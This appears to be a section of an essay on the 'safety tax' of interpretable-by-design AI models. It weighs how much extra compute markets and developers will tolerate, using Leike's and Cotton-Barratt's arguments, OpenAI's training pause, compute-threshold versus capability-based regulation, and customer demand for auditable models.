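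Unlike the models so far, *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) lets the safety tax change irregularly over time. It treats the tax as a curve, plotting the ratio of safety investment to capability investment against capability. Some problems have a solution that costs little once found, such as error-correcting codes for noisy signals. Others, such as computer security, need continuing work. Cotton-Barratt guesses that the height of the curve's peak matters most for whether developers can coordinate, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and where the curve settles. A tax that never exceeded 0.1% of capability investment would be relatively easy to manage, while one of 1,000 times that investment would need "some very serious coordination".

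Interpretable designs fall at both ends of this range. Producing the labels for a concept layer is close to a one-time task, because the same list can serve many models. Weight-sparse training, at its present k, is near Cotton-Barratt's hardest case. Safety is also a matter of degree, as Cotton-Barratt points out, so a developer could accept more risk in exchange for a lower k by making a model only partly interpretable.

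### Is 10% too much?

Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* makes the strictest published claim about how large a cost a market will tolerate. It argues that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because a company that is 10% more expensive than its competitors could lose many customers in the long run. This claim concerns running costs. Under the 20-token rule, a design with a k of about 1.21 would add 10% to the cost of each query.

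The claim assumes that competitors sell nearly identical products. Testing it would require two equally good models at different prices and a record of what customers did. Suppose one coding agent cost twice as much per task as an equally good rival, a premium of 100%, or ten times Leike's figure. If most of its users left, that would strongly support Leike, and if most stayed, a 10% tax would look tolerable. The available evidence on prices is less direct.

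Customers will evidently pay much more for a better model. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models, and takes this as a sign that it was about five times as large. This price gap doesn't show that customers would pay more for an equally good model that is easier to understand.

Prices also routinely move by more than 10%. Anthropic's top models cost 20% less per token in November than in June. According to *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026), an opinion column in Argentina's Infobae, OpenAI and Anthropic both launched cheaper models on 22 September. A developer whose costs were 10% higher could match its rivals' prices by accepting a lower margin, at least for a while. The market seems sensitive to price, as Leike says, but companies already cope with changes well above 10%.

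OpenAI's recent experience is the best evidence on the other side. The company resumed training 11 days after its September pause, and it has since admitted that the pause made it less competitive. At g = 6, 11 days corresponds to a k of only about 1.06. OpenAI made the admission while arguing for common rules, so it had a reason to emphasise the damage. However, Infobae cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's revenue was about $50 billion a year at the end of November, almost the same as in September and nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. OpenAI did not confirm this, and replied that its sales to businesses had doubled in the third quarter. Competition from cheaper models or a shortage of computing power could explain the stall just as well as the pause.

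OpenAI has less room for new costs than it used to. By Infobae's count, it owes about $710 billion over several years under four of its computing contracts, which is 14 times its current annual revenue. Its president, Greg Brockman, reportedly told staff in December that revenue was now the company's "north star".

Companies' choices so far are consistent with a limit somewhat above 10% for a short time and somewhat below 10% permanently. Anthropic ran its first classifiers, which added 23.7% to compute, only until it found a design that used less. OpenAI accepts about 20% extra on monitored inference, but only for its own development, not for every customer query. No frontier developer has accepted a k as high as 1.5 across a whole product, though a leader three months ahead could in theory sustain it. A k of 100 is too high under every assumption considered here.

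### When 100 times the compute could be acceptable

Leike makes an exception for AI systems that do alignment research. A company that uses such a system internally isn't selling it in competition with rival systems, and its results could benefit everyone, so it can be far less efficient than a commercial system. The total cost is what matters, and Leike concludes that a performance tax of 10 or even 100 times could be acceptable.

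The acceptable tax depends on how much work it applies to. If each new generation of AI needs its own alignment research, developers pay the tax each time. If the tax multiplies compute by 100, research that would otherwise take 0.1% of a model's development cost would take about 10%, which a developer might accept, but research that would otherwise take 1% would cost as much as developing the model. Leike adds that this works only if the tax doesn't rise much from one generation to the next, since otherwise it compounds.

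In Leike's other case, researchers need to find a single method that works for AI of any capability. Success then depends on whether the total cost is less than the amount humanity could raise in time. Unless the two amounts are close, even a large tax makes success more expensive without changing its likelihood. In both cases, delay is harder to accept than expense, because if alignment research falls behind capabilities, the only remedy is to slow everyone down.

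The exception fits weight-sparse models better if researchers study them than if the models do the research. Gao and colleagues hope for a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOPs to train. A sparse version would take about a third of a 10^26 FLOP training run at 100 times the compute, and about three such runs at 1,000 times. A large developer could pay for the 100-times version without giving up a product, if the team could make the method work at that size. But GPT-3 was far from able to do alignment research, and a sparse model that could do it would have to match a much stronger dense model. Even if that dense model took only 10^25 FLOPs to train, the sparse one would take 10^27 at 100 times the compute.

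### What would raise the limit

A binding rule would remove much of the competitive penalty, because rivals would have the same costs. The two companies that have slowed down most publicly now ask for one. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports Amodei's view that only law can ensure most companies comply. Private agreements also carry a legal risk. In September, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to hold back their products. They sued six days after the heads of the leading companies publicly supported slowing down.

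The kind of rule matters more for interpretable models than for most safety measures. A limit on training compute would put them at a large disadvantage. If every developer had to stop at 10^26 FLOPs, an interpretable model with a k of 10 would be only as capable as a dense model trained with 10^25. Regulation that starts at a compute threshold would also disadvantage them. McCandlish says Anthropic now wants rules to apply from 10^25 FLOPs instead of 10^26, and an interpretable model would reach either threshold at a lower capability than its dense competitors.

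A limit on capability would have the opposite effect. A developer with a k of 2 could reach the same ceiling as everyone else by spending twice as much on training, and its rivals could not use their savings to get further ahead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something similar. As Kaplan describes it, companies would adopt common limits based partly on loss, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A company might then pay a good deal for interpretability, because it would be a way to get permission to advance.

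Kaplan objects that reinforcement learning can raise capability without changing the loss. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, including tests of finished models and external auditors inside companies. OpenAI's latest proposal lacks a number, a deadline and a referee.

Even a well-designed rule would not remove all of developers' resistance to a large tax. Leike points out that a company with no competitors would still dislike one, because weaker models are worth less to customers and each day of delay loses sales. A US rule also would not bind Chinese developers, so it could impose a k of at most 2 to 4.5, the range estimated above, without the US losing its lead.

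Customers could also raise the limit by paying more for models they can audit. Jensen and colleagues allow θ to be zero or negative for markets like self-driving cars, where few people would buy a product that performed well but wasn't safe. A bank that had to explain its lending decisions might similarly refuse to buy a capable language model it couldn't audit. If such customers paid 30% more per query, and the price reflected compute, the premium would cover the extra cost of running a model with a k of about 1.7, but not necessarily the cost of training it. Guide Labs is betting on this kind of demand, but it has not shown how much customers will pay.

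Developers accept a cost most easily when they expect to earn it back. RLHF spread through the industry because customers preferred the results, and probes spread because they were cheaper than the alternative. Interpretability by design could spread in the same way if understanding a model helped researchers improve it. A single discovery that made training 1.2 times as efficient would more than offset a k of 1.1, and Amodei says companies regularly find improvements of that size. But the discovery would probably work on dense models too, in which case developers would profit most by using interpretable models for research and selling dense ones.
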